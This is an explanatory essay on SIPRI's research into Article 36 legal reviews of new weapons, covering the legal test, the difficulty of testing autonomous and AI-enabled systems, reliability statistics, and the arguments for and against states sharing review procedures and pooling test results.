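# SIPRI's research on Article 36 weapon reviews and the case for sharing review practice

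## What an Article 36 review is and how SIPRI came to study it

An Article 36 review is a state's check on whether a new weapon would break international law. The duty to conduct one comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Governments do the reviews themselves, usually in secret, and no international body examines the results. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that states should tell each other how they conduct these reviews, work out best practice and cooperate on testing. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) gave the main reason. Finding out whether a weapon with autonomous functions can comply with the law requires costly tests and scarce expertise, and most states had no review procedure. Reviews are needed because treaties single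 out only some types of weapon. Broad and abstract rules govern most of what states have in their arsenals, as Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review*, and somebody has to apply those rules to each weapon before soldiers use it.

### The duty and the states it binds

Article 36 requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. The duty therefore starts while the weapon is still a research project, and it applies to states that buy weapons abroad as much as to those that build them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that a buyer cannot simply adopt the seller's conclusion, because sellers exaggerate and the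 buyer may plan to use the weapon in a way that the seller never considered.

A secondhand weapon counts as "new" under Article 36 when a state acquires it for the first time. Weapons that a state already owned when it joined the protocol fall outside the article, at least in theory, but Boulanin reports general agreement that a modified weapon needs review if the modification could change what the weapon does. Buchan says the change must be material. On his account, an army that makes a drone lighter to save fuel needs no new review, but one that rewrites its defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks does.

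The protocol has 175 states parties. Jevglevskaja's list of the states outside it includes the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey, so several large militaries have no treaty duty under Article 36. Lawyers have looked for the same duty in customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The protocol's very wide membership supports the argument that custom includes this duty, as does the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already contained a duty of this sort. But Buchan sees two problems with the argument. Researchers can name only about 20 states that conduct reviews, and the states outside the protocol that conduct them do not call them a legal duty. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of Defense Department policy and has said at the UN that it does not regard Article 36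 as custom. Israel calls reviews the best instrument for keeping its weapons lawful but says the article does not bind it.

A second argument rests on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that this implies a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. A state would have to check a weapon before fielding it, and only against humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state. On this reading, the United States and Israel must conduct some kind of review, but not a full Article 36 review. This seems the most defensible position, since it does not depend on state practice,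 of which there is very little.

### Weapon, means and method

The protocol defines none of its three terms. "Weapon" is the easiest to define. It refers to something with an offensive capability that a force can use against a person or an object, and the ICRC and most reviewing states include non-lethal weapons and weapons for use against equipment. States still differ on which weapons the protocol covers. Germany takes it to cover only conventional weapons, not nuclear, chemical or biological ones. According to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the Dutch authorities work without strict definitions and examine any instrument intended to cause harm or damage.

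A means of warfare is military equipment that is not itself a weapon but affects the offensive capability of the force that has it. Boulanin gives the example of a surveillance system, which needs a review if it collects and processes information for targeting. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Lavender, an Israeli AI system that marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets. He counts it as a means of warfare even though human officers make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain would not count as a means of warfare.

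A method of warfare is the way a force uses its weapons and equipment. Buchan's examples include high-altitude bombing and attacks with swarms of AI-enabled drones. The term covers settled ways of fighting, but not the tactics a commander chooses on a particular day.

Reviewers have to consider a weapon together with how it will be used, because the same weapon may be lawful when used in one way and unlawful in another. But a soldier can shoot a prisoner with an ordinary rifle, and if reviews counted such misuse, almost no weapon would pass. States and the ICRC therefore accept that a review should examine only the "normal or expected use" of a weapon. In its commentary on the protocol, the ICRC explains that almost any weapon can be misused and that a state need not foresee every misuse. Reviewers should still check the manufacturer's claims. Belgium's review commission, for instance, considers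 only the normal and foreseen use of a weapon, but it may run its own tests, and it also looks at the dangers the weapon leaves behind for civilians, such as toxic waste or unexploded devices.

### The legal test

Boulanin, following the ICRC, breaks the legal assessment into three steps.

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty the state has joined, or a rule of customary law, already bans or restricts the weapon or the planned way of using it. Such bans cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Reviewers in different countries can correctly reach different answers about the same weapon, because states have joined different treaties. A state that has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions must reject a cluster bomb at this point, while a state outside that convention may have to go on to the next step.

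If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewer turns to the general rules that apply to all weapons. The first rule, which mostly protects combatants, bars weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Another bars indiscriminate weapons, which by their nature strike military targets and civilians without distinction. The protocol also prohibits weapons that their users intend, or should expect, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment".

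Boulanin adds that reviewers of autonomous weapon systems should also ask whether the system can comply with the rules on conducting an attack. These are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. A soldier with a rifle has to do all of this himself, but with an autonomous weapon, compliance depends partly on how well the machine works.

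The third step is the Martens Clause, though lawyers disagree about whether it belongs in the test. The clause dates from 1899 and is now in Article 1 of the protocol. Under it, where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers treat it as a separate test, so that a weapon could fail for offending public conscience even if it broke no other rule. Two judges of the International Court of Justice took roughly this view in dissenting opinions on nuclear weapons in 1996, and Human Rights Watch has invoked the clause against fully autonomous weapons. The United States told other governments in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. Buchan leaves the clause out of his own outline of the review, concluding that state practice does not support a separate test and that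 the clause is better used to interpret other rules.

Reviewers also differ in how they treat the clause in practice. Belgium keeps it in mind without considering it separately, and New Zealand does not specifically consider it. The dispute probably makes no difference for most weapons, because the general rules already apply to every weapon and it is hard to think of one that would reach the third step with no relevant rule covering it. The clause becomes important only if a weapon that has passed every other test can still fail because of it, and autonomous weapons are the case people have in mind.

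Lawyers also disagree about whether human rights law applies in armed conflict alongside humanitarian law or is displaced by it entirely. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on a peacekeeping mission may use the same weapon for police work. Some states also consider likely changes in the law. Article 36 does not require this, but doing so can save a government from buying a weapon it will soon have to give up.

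The test can lead to different results for incendiary weapons, which harm by fire, depending on their intended use. Buchan notes that no general ban on them exists, although a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular types of weapon, restricts their use. On his account, the rule against unnecessary suffering prohibits using them against people but not against equipment. If an army wants an incendiary round to destroy vehicles and buildings, the reviewer can approve it on condition that troops never fire it at people and use it only where nobody is present. The army then writes this condition into its operating procedures. If the army wanted the round for use against infantry, its normal use would be unlawful and the reviewer should reject it. For a small charge that engineers place by hand to burn their own abandoned equipment, the reviewer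 might set no conditions.

The Netherlands uses only these three outcomes, and its authorities told SIPRI that very few weapons had passed without conditions. So much of a typical review involves deciding where, when and against what the armed forces may use a weapon, not just whether to approve it.

### What the article leaves out

Article 36 prescribes no procedure. The ICRC infers in its commentary that states must set up some internal process, but a standing committee, a temporary one or a single defence ministry official would all do. Buchan thinks that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser at hand, though he doubts that this would work for complex AI systems. The article does not require states to publish a review, or even to announce that one has taken place. Dienelt (2018), in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*,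 describes the duty to review as an obligation of conduct, not of result. A state must make the determination, but the article does not specify what conclusions it should draw. That makes compliance very hard for outsiders to judge.

The negotiators considered international oversight of weapons but left it out of Article 36. Dienelt traces the provision to talks in 1971 and 1972, where six delegations, including the United States, proposed something similar. A later draft went much further and would have set up a committee of 31 states parties to recommend bans or restrictions on particular conventional weapons, which a special conference could then have turned into agreements. Others proposed an independent institution to gather facts about weapons. Opponents replied that these proposals could imply disarmament, which was outside the scope of the talks. The delegates eventually recommended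 a separate conference on conventional weapons, which led to the CCW in 1980. That treaty took over international bargaining on particular weapons, while Article 36 kept a review that each state conducts alone.

The main practical help for reviewers is a guide that the ICRC published in 2006. It draws on state practice and suggests which weapons to review, which law to apply and what technical and medical evidence to collect. It also covers how to set up a review mechanism (the standing body and procedure a state uses for its reviews), who should sit on it, whose authority it should come under and how it might reach decisions. States do not have to follow this advice.

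An update to the guide has long been in preparation. An ICRC legal adviser spoke of one in October 2016, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* described it as forthcoming in July 2019. Buchan still relied on the 2006 text in 2026, which suggests that no revised edition has replaced it. If so, the standard guide predates the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons.

### SIPRI's meetings and publications

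SIPRI came to the subject through the debate over autonomous weapons. States began to discuss these weapons under the CCW in 2013, and experts met informally in Geneva in May 2014 and April 2015. Participants generally agreed that states should prevent the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and speakers repeatedly pointed to Article 36 as a way to do it. Boulanin saw that governments were relying on a national procedure that most of them did not have.

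SIPRI held an expert seminar in Stockholm on 29–30 September 2015, and Germany's Federal Foreign Office paid for it. Six states took part: France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Experts from SIPRI, the ICRC, the Swedish Red Cross and two Swedish defence institutions guided the discussion. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. All six states already conducted reviews (Germany had set up its permanent steering group only that March), so the seminar could draw on their experience. None of the states without a review procedure, which SIPRI most hopes to help, took part.

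Boulanin's paper followed in November. According to the press release, *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy*, SIPRI scheduled the launch at the UN in Geneva for the day the CCW states were to decide whether to begin more formal talks. The paper gives Boulanin's own takeaways from the seminar. He takes sole responsibility for it and warns that its views are not necessarily those of the participants or the German funder. When the paper describes a point as "generally accepted", this is therefore Boulanin's judgment and doesn't show that the six governments agreed on it.

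On 20–21 September 2017, SIPRI held a larger and broader meeting, where 75 experts from governments and civil society discussed cyber-technologies, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement. Its partners were the Swedish and Dutch foreign ministries and Canada's Department of National Defence. *Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), one of two publications that came out that December, gives key takeaways from the conference. Its main finding is that the three fields raise similar difficulties for reviewers despite their technical differences. Like the 2015 paper, it is the authors' account of a meeting, and the states that attended did not adopt it.

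For the compendium, SIPRI sent a questionnaire to the relevant authorities in nine countries, and Boulanin and Verbruggen summarised the answers country by country, including who conducts the review, how the state interprets Article 36 and what evidence the reviewers use. They wanted to give states a chance to show their commitment to the law, provide a factual basis for discussing best practice, and offer models to governments that were setting up or reforming a procedure. Because the entries summarise the authorities' own answers, they are much closer to official positions than anything in the other two publications, but they also depend on what each authority chose to say about its own work.

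## Why new technologies are hard to review

To judge whether a weapon that finds its own targets is lawful, a reviewer needs to know the law and also needs test results that show how the weapon will behave. Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. This one recognises armoured vehicles through a camera and attacks them without an operator's approval. The example is hypothetical, but Boulanin cited an American design of the same general kind, LOCAAS, in 2015.

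### From evidence to conditions of use

Boulanin lists three kinds of evidence for a review. The manufacturer supplies documents on a munition's characteristics and performance. The armed forces explain how they intend to use it, for example against tank columns in open country. Independent testers report on how it works in the field, what it does to the human body and how reliable its technology is.

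With this evidence, the reviewer can use a checklist that Boulanin drew up for weapons with automated or autonomous features. The first question is whether the weapon, in its planned use, can comply with the general rules on suffering, indiscriminate effects and the environment. An ordinary anti-tank warhead would probably pass, so most of the work concerns the recognition software. The reviewer then considers whether the munition can comply by itself with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. If it cannot, the reviewer considers what restrictions the army could place on its use. If it can, the next question is how far automation improves on the army's existing weapons.

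The munition may do well on distinction but badly on proportionality. In 2015, Boulanin wrote that some weapons could already tell simple targets such as tanks and radars apart, but that none could assess its surroundings well enough to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, is perhaps a partial exception. Buchan writes that it predicts whether an incoming rocket will hit a populated area and allows for falling debris when it times an interception, but that calculation is narrow. The munition would have to judge whether destroying a particular tank justifies endangering a family in the house next to it. If it cannot, a commander has to make that judgement before launch, for every place the munition might strike.

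The next three questions on the checklist apply only to weapons that select and fire at targets autonomously. They ask whether using the weapon could violate the target's right to life or dignity, whether it could be unacceptable under the Martens Clause, and whether it could leave nobody responsible for a violation of the law. The objection about dignity seems weaker for a munition that attacks vehicles than for one that targets individuals, although vehicles such as tanks have people inside. The question of responsibility is harder because, if the munition hits an ambulance, the programmers, the manufacturer and the commander could all blame one another. Boulanin leaves open which of them should answer for it. Finally, the reviewer considers whether future law is likely to ban or restrict the weapon, which is possible here because states are discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

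Most of these questions need test results. Boulanin gives seven things that tests can establish, and each of them applies to the munition:

| Aim of the test | What testers might check on the munition |
|---|---|
| The programming respects international law | It does not attack vehicles that carry a red cross |
| The system performs as intended in normal conditions | It finds tanks in the terrain and weather where the army expects to fight |
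| The effects are not indiscriminate, needlessly injurious or severely harmful to the environment | Blast and fragments stay within the expected radius |
| Safety and anti-tamper mechanisms limit the risk and consequences of losing control | It disarms itself after a system failure or cyberattack |
| The probability of failure is acceptable | Recognition, navigation and the fuse all meet the required reliability |
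| Humans keep adequate control | Trained operators understand its status reports and can call off an attack |
| The consequences of misuse, failure or cyberattack are foreseeable | Testers know where it will come down if the engine stops |

The test results also affect the conditions of use. For weapons that automate targeting, Boulanin suggests limits on how long and where they operate, and on whether they may attack people or only equipment. The reviewer might approve the munition for 20-minute flights over open ground, against vehicles only.

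Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in conditions where it can comply with the law. Testers therefore have to find the conditions in which a weapon fails, because a commander could not use an overall pass mark to decide when not to deploy it.

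### Where testing becomes difficult

Testers have to examine a loitering munition's hardware, chiefly its sensors, separately from its software, and then test the whole weapon. A camera that produces sharp images and a program that classifies sharp images correctly may still fail together when the munition shakes in flight. Functions other than recognition matter too. Boulanin points out that a fault in the flight controls, or a cyberattack on them, could crash the munition into a populated area.

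The munition may also depend on external equipment. Suppose it uses satellite navigation, a radio link, a ground radar and a digital map. If each of these either works or fails, there are 16 possible combinations, and at least one of the four has failed in 15 of them. Partial failures, such as a map that is a month out of date, add many more. Boulanin says testers may need to analyse many such scenarios when a weapon works as part of a larger system.

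The lawyer also can't settle the matter by reading the code, because complex weapon software runs to millions of lines. Boulanin notes that a dedicated team of engineers sometimes has to test it while others are still writing it. A reviewer who arrives when the weapon is finished has to rely largely on what those engineers recorded. This is a good practical reason to begin the review early, apart from the wording of Article 36.

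Weapons still need tests when a person is in charge of each attack. The army could change the munition so that it proposes targets for an operator to approve. But people tend to accept a computer's suggestions and stop looking for evidence against them. Because of this tendency, called automation bias, the operator may approve an attack on the wrong vehicle. So testers need to study the operator and the machine together, preferably with some wrong suggestions mixed in, because approval provides very little control if operators approve every suggestion.

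In 2015 the most serious problem was the lack of a reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomous features. According to a US Air Force report that Boulanin quoted, engineers could build highly autonomous systems but lacked suitable methods to certify them. Existing methods worked poorly for systems that adapt or respond disproportionately to small changes in their surroundings. Boulanin also warned that software depends on its designers' assumptions about the world, so a weapon may react unexpectedly to an event they didn't account for.

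SIPRI returned to the problem at a side event in Geneva on 10 April 2018, which Boulanin moderated. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told the audience that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions its engineers had in mind. Outside those conditions, it soon becomes unpredictable. If engineers develop a munition for dry farmland, good results there are little evidence of how it will behave over a snow-covered town. Hagström thought perfect predictability impossible and wanted extensive testing and competent operators instead. Richard Moyes, director of the British organisation Article 36, put more weight on human control, but conceded that it requires accurate information about the weapon's time frame, environment and objectives, which is not always available.

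Eight years later, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) write in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that established test methods still do not transfer easily to many AI systems. These systems can be opaque, meaning nobody can trace how they reach a result, and brittle, meaning they perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. An enemy may also have tampered with that data in ways that testing under normal conditions would not reveal. Buchan adds that if no one can explain why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians very well in tests, its success may owe more to luck than to sound design. For example, a munition that learned to recognise tanks mainly from pictures of tanks on muddy ground might be responding to the mud rather than the tanks.

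The reviewing state often lacks the evidence it needs to find such faults. Goussac and Liivoja observe that private developers hold much of the test data and expertise, and that trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical staff can keep the information from reviewers. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) say that procurement authorities need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and that the contract is the place to specify what a supplier must deliver and prove. If the army buying the munition does not ask for the test data before it signs, the reviewer may have no way to get it later.

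### How accurate is accurate enough?

Even after good tests, a reviewer must interpret the results, because the rules of distinction and proportionality don't specify how reliably a weapon must recognise lawful targets. Boulanin imagines a weapon that recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time and asks whether 80 per cent would be enough. He says it depends on the intended use, the type of target, the weapon's expected effect and the environment.

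The figure of 80 per cent does not show what the munition does the rest of the time. If it misses one tank in five and flies on, it is mediocre but not necessarily unlawful, whereas if it attacks a bus instead, the failure is a legal matter. The reviewer therefore also needs the rate at which the munition mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks.

Suppose a type of munition identifies 80 per cent of tanks as targets, but also 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. If the munitions pass ten tanks and ten civilian lorries in a desert, they would identify eight tanks and an average of 0.1 lorries as targets, so about one target in 80 would be civilian. Over a town with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same software would identify eight tanks and an average of ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of the targets would be civilian. A reviewer could reasonably approve the munition for the desert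 and forbid its use over the town.

Test scores are also uncertain. If the munition recognises 80 tanks in 100 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. That range applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Boulanin quotes two specialists, Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson, who say that no single pass-or-fail test can establish reliability. The reviewer has to decide what error rate to accept and how sure they must be that the weapon meets it.

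A reviewer could choose a threshold by comparing the munition with what the army would otherwise use, as Boulanin's checklist partly does. A munition that makes occasional mistakes may still harm fewer civilians than artillery fire on the same road. The comparison is useful, but it cannot replace the legal test, because a weapon can be better than the alternative and still be unlawful. The reviewer also has to choose the right alternative. Instead of using the munition over the town, the army might have sent a patrol to look, or not attacked at all.

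States have not settled the matter since. In 2026, Goussac and Boulanin were still recommending that governments publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. This would help manufacturers, who may not know what level of performance a reviewer will require. But a published error rate would mean little unless governments also specified the conditions in which the weapon must achieve it, as the example of the desert and the town shows.

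### Cyber weapons, AI and enhanced soldiers

Boulanin and Verbruggen found similar challenges beyond autonomous weapons, in cyberwarfare technologies, AI and robotics, and human enhancement. They describe these fields as ranging from mature to still experimental, and expect all three to have a dramatic impact on how armed forces apply force and make critical decisions.

Reviewers in the cyber field may not agree on what a weapon is. Buchan reports that some states regard the deletion of data as an attack. On that view, a program that wipes the records of an enemy supply depot is a weapon and needs a review, even if it breaks nothing physical. A state that looks only for physical harm could conclude that it is not a weapon. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes proposals for software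 reviews and operational legal reviews as ways to deal with this uncertainty, and suggests that states could extend the same approach to AI.

An enemy can deliberately cause AI and robotic systems to make the mistakes that a reviewer is trying to rule out. Buchan's example is a school bus altered so that a recognition system misidentifies it as a military transport. A loitering munition using that system might pass every ordinary test and still attack the bus. Testers would have to look for deceptions as well as accidental errors, and they could never be sure they had thought of every deception.

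Human enhancement covers technologies that improve soldiers' abilities. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnologies and Their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that military laboratories are exploring direct links between soldiers' brains and uncrewed systems. The technology also has civilian uses, which makes it hard to say when a review should start. Boulanin explains that equipment with both civilian and military uses needs a review only if it directly contributes to the conduct of warfare. An implant that helps a patient move a cursor would not meet that condition, but it probably would once a soldier used it to steer an armed drone. The reviewer would then need evidence about the drone, the implant and the soldier's brain.

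Few military lawyers could assess all of this alone. Boulanin and Verbruggen, quoted by Buchan, say that reviewers need "a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience". The finding that cyber weapons, AI and human enhancement pose similar challenges is convincing with regard to expertise and uncertain effects. It fits cyber weapons and AI best, since both consist largely of software. Human enhancement seems to fit less well, because testers cannot put a soldier through thousands of simulated failures as they can a program.

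### When the software changes after the review

Reviewers normally assess a weapon at a particular time and assume it will change little afterwards. Goussac and Liivoja point out that suppliers now update and retrain military AI throughout its service. Their earlier Lieber Institute article, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), compares buying some of these systems to buying a service rather than a product. Reviewers then have to decide which changes make a weapon "new" enough to need another review.

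In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a case, discussed at a symposium in May 2025, that fits the loitering munition well. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the weapon's sensors no longer recognise them as military targets until engineers update the software. In a war like the one in Ukraine, where each side adapts quickly to the other, the army may need such an update within hours. Under US Army rules, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate its legal approval, and a central office in the army's legal branch must review it again. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep up.

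States differ on whether a change like the tyre update requires a new review. Buchan quotes a British statement from 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Damian Copeland sets out a process with three stages: informing designers of the law, deciding whether the weapon is legal before it is used, and monitoring it in service. Buchan rejects continuous review and keeps to his test of a material change.

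Buchan's rule is hard to apply to learned software, although it seems to require less work. The tyre update has a modest purpose, since the munition is still supposed to attack tanks, but after retraining it might also attack farm lorries that carry tyres. Nobody can tell from an update's purpose whether its effects are material, so someone has to test it, and testing is the most demanding part of the review. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of recognition tests after every update and return the weapon to the lawyers if its errors increase or change in kind. The test set would also need updating, since an old one might contain no lorries with tyres.

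McKee and Colclough propose several ways to speed up the legal work. Lawyers with military units could do preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval. Headquarters could instead approve a basic system and let regional commands review modifications to it. It could also set up a fast-track board that uses AI tools to sort cases by priority. These changes would shorten the queue, but a lawyer near the front would still need test results, and Buchan's doubts about reviewing complex AI in the field would still apply. Letting regional commands review modifications looks the most promising if headquarters also decides in advance which tests an update must pass.

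Some systems can keep learning during operations, so there may be no separate update to review. If the munition changed how it identified tanks after every flight, the version that flew on Friday might behave differently from the one that testers approved on Monday. Buchan says that if technical experts cannot satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewers may have to limit it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to reject the weapon. A simpler solution for the munition is to switch off learning before each flight and test any new version on the ground.

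## What SIPRI wants states to share, and the objections

Few defence ministries could do all this testing alone, so SIPRI says they should help each other. That could mean four things, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them "transparency" or "cooperation". The table shows what each would mean for the loitering munition.

| Proposal | What it would mean for the munition | Boulanin's position in 2015 |
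|---|---|---|
| Share procedures | A state explains who reviews such weapons, when, and on what evidence | States should do it |
| Agree best practice or common standards | States settle which tests a review of such a munition should include | In favour of best practice, tentative about standards, against a single model |
| Pool tests and expertise | Several buyers divide up the trials and exchange the results | Worth investigating, particularly within alliances |
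| Disclose findings | A state tells others that it rejected the munition, and why | Does not ask for it |

Boulanin argues most firmly for sharing review procedures. He concludes that states should support the information-sharing initiatives already proposed in the CCW, and that a government could describe its review mechanism even if it did not want to reveal individual reviews. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had already called for transparency in legal reviews of robotic systems in 2013, according to Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). SIPRI then shared some of this information itself, through its 2017 conference and its compendium of nine national procedures.

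Boulanin offers his own list of best practices. Reviews should start as early as possible, preferably at a key decision point in procurement, and continue until the weapon is in use. Reviewers should keep a written record so that nobody overlooks the restrictions they set. They should consult military, medical and technical experts. The lawyers among them should have some technical training, and engineers should learn what the law requires. He is much more cautious about standards, saying only that exchange could help states identify "possible standards" for weapons with autonomous features.

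He is also cautious about cooperation on testing. He thinks it could reduce costs, but recommends only that states look into it within military alliances.

The ICRC has gone further than SIPRI on disclosing findings. The British campaign group Article 36 reported in a briefing paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting that the ICRC wanted states to consider telling others when a weapon fails a review. The group knew of no evidence that any state had done so. A government about to buy a weapon would probably learn more from another state's rejection of it than from any description of a review committee, but disclosing a rejection is also the most that anyone could ask of the state that made it.

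### Why exchange should help

The argument for sharing review procedures is partly that Article 36 gives states no method and few have developed one. In 2015, Boulanin knew of only 12 to 15 states with a review mechanism. A few months later, the campaign group Article 36 put the number at fewer than 30. Some states may conduct reviews without disclosing them.

Testing advanced weapons costs more than most states can afford alone. A state can describe its review committee, its timetable and the evidence it requires without revealing a weapon's range or weaknesses. Sharing these details should therefore improve reviews at little risk and give governments more reason to trust each other's reviews.

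These premises are well supported, but the one about cost is a reason to pool tests, not to share procedures. Knowing how Germany organises its steering group would not help a ministry pay for 300 trials. SIPRI does propose pooling tests, but more hesitantly than it proposes sharing procedures.

The conclusion also depends on Boulanin's prediction that more openness about procedures "could become a virtuous circle". States that compare their procedures could develop guidance on how to interpret Article 36, which would strengthen confidence in reviews. They could also learn from each other's mistakes and identify good practice, which would give governments without a procedure something to copy. For this to be a circle, the better reviews and greater confidence would then have to persuade more governments to describe their own procedures. Boulanin gives no example of a state that started conducting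 reviews because another state had published its procedure.

Whether the prediction comes true depends largely on why states do not conduct reviews. Boulanin suggests that some may not know about the duty or understand it. Others may lack money, lawyers or engineers. Some have no arms industry and trust the seller to have checked the weapon. He recommends finding out which of these reasons apply, which seems like the right place to start because each needs a different remedy. A published procedure would be very useful to a ministry that wants to conduct reviews but does not know how. It would be much less useful to one with no engineers, and of no use to one that does not want to conduct reviews.

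The claim that sharing builds confidence is weaker. A state that describes its procedure shows that it has a review committee, but not that the committee ever blocks a weapon. The NGO Article 36 pointed to a lack of evidence that national reviews had prevented the adoption of problematic weapons. A government could publish an exemplary procedure and then ignore it, which would give its neighbours false confidence. A more modest version of SIPRI's argument is easier to accept. Officials setting up a new review procedure can save time by drawing on the nine worked examples, and a parliament can use a published procedure as a standard to hold its defence ministry to.

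### What pooled tests could prove

Pooling would directly address the cost of testing. To illustrate (the example is not SIPRI's), suppose five states are considering the same loitering munition, and each wants to know how reliably it breaks off an attack when the operator orders it to. Testers give the order in many trials, and the munition breaks off the attack every time. How reliable do those trials show it to be?

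If the munition's true reliability were R, the chance that it would pass n independent trials without a failure would be R multiplied by itself n times. Testers can claim a reliability of at least R, with 95 per cent confidence, once that chance falls to 5 per cent or less. The number of trials they need is therefore

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up.

This gives 59 trials for a reliability of 95 per cent and 299 for 99 per cent. If each trial uses up a munition, many buyers would be unable to run 299.

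A state that runs 60 flawless trials can therefore claim 95 per cent by itself. If all five do so and combine their results, they have 300 flawless trials, just enough to claim 99 per cent. Each state has run only 60 trials but can now rule out, at the same level of confidence, that the munition ignores more than one order in 100, instead of one in 20. However, a single failure in the pool would raise the number of trials needed to claim 99 per cent to 473.

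The sum also works only if the trials are independent and the weapon, software and conditions match. Five teams that replay the same 60 recorded scenarios have not run 300 independent trials. If the supplier updates the software halfway through, the results from before and after the update come from two different products. If one state tests in snow and another in the desert, they learn more about where the munition works, but each has only 60 trials in its own climate and can claim only 95 per cent there.

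States would also have to report their failures. If a sixth state had seen the munition ignore two orders and not reported it, the other five would be badly misled by their own perfect record. So states that want to pool tests need to agree in advance on the test protocol, the software version and a rule that every participant reports all its results. That amounts to a common standard, at least among the participants, which makes pooling more demanding than it looks.

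Boulanin mentions two other ways to save money. A state can let the manufacturer run the tests under agreed conditions and send a military adviser to check that the work meets the agreed standard, as the United States does. It can also use computer simulations, which make 299 trials affordable, but somebody still has to check that the simulated results match how the munition behaves in reality.

Even with perfect test data, the five states could still reach different legal conclusions. The munition responds to orders equally reliably for every buyer that uses the same version in the same conditions, but the buyers may have joined different treaties and may plan to use it in different places. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Belgium's review commission, for example, may rely on other states' tests but gives its own legal advice.

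### Secrecy and liability

The obvious objection to sharing is that governments have good reasons to keep their weapons secret. SIPRI has a good reply when it comes to procedures, since a state can explain how it conducts reviews without mentioning any particular weapon. Test results are harder to share. Boulanin concedes that states may not want to disclose sensitive technical information, and he expects the code of autonomous weapons to remain highly classified. The results most useful to a buyer would also help an enemy. If an army learned that the munition could not recognise tanks with tyres on them, it would put tyres on its tanks.

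Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Dutch authorities restrict access to their reviews even within the government, partly because the files may contain companies' proprietary information.

Cooperation within alliances avoids some of these problems, because allies already share secrets and often buy the same weapons. Such cooperation would do less for the states SIPRI most wants to help. A country with no review procedure, few engineers and no powerful allies would have only descriptions of other countries' review committees to learn from.

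Boulanin also says that states may withhold test results to avoid liability, but he doesn't explain or answer this fear. A government might worry that another state will rely on its results, kill civilians and blame the tester. An agreement that each state remains responsible for its own review would partly address that worry. A government might also worry that its own results will prove it knew about a fault before it used the weapon. No disclaimer would help with that, and it isn't clear that one should, because victims have a strong claim to find out if a state knowingly fielded a munition that doesn't stop when ordered to.

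### Should every state follow the same process?

J. McClelland in 2003 and W. H. Parks in 2005 argued against a single model for weapon reviews. Boulanin reports that they thought states differ too much in their needs, staff and money for one procedure to suit them all. McClelland added that a uniform system would make it harder for a state to fit legal reviews into its own way of buying weapons. Parks concluded that having a review programme matters more than the form it takes.

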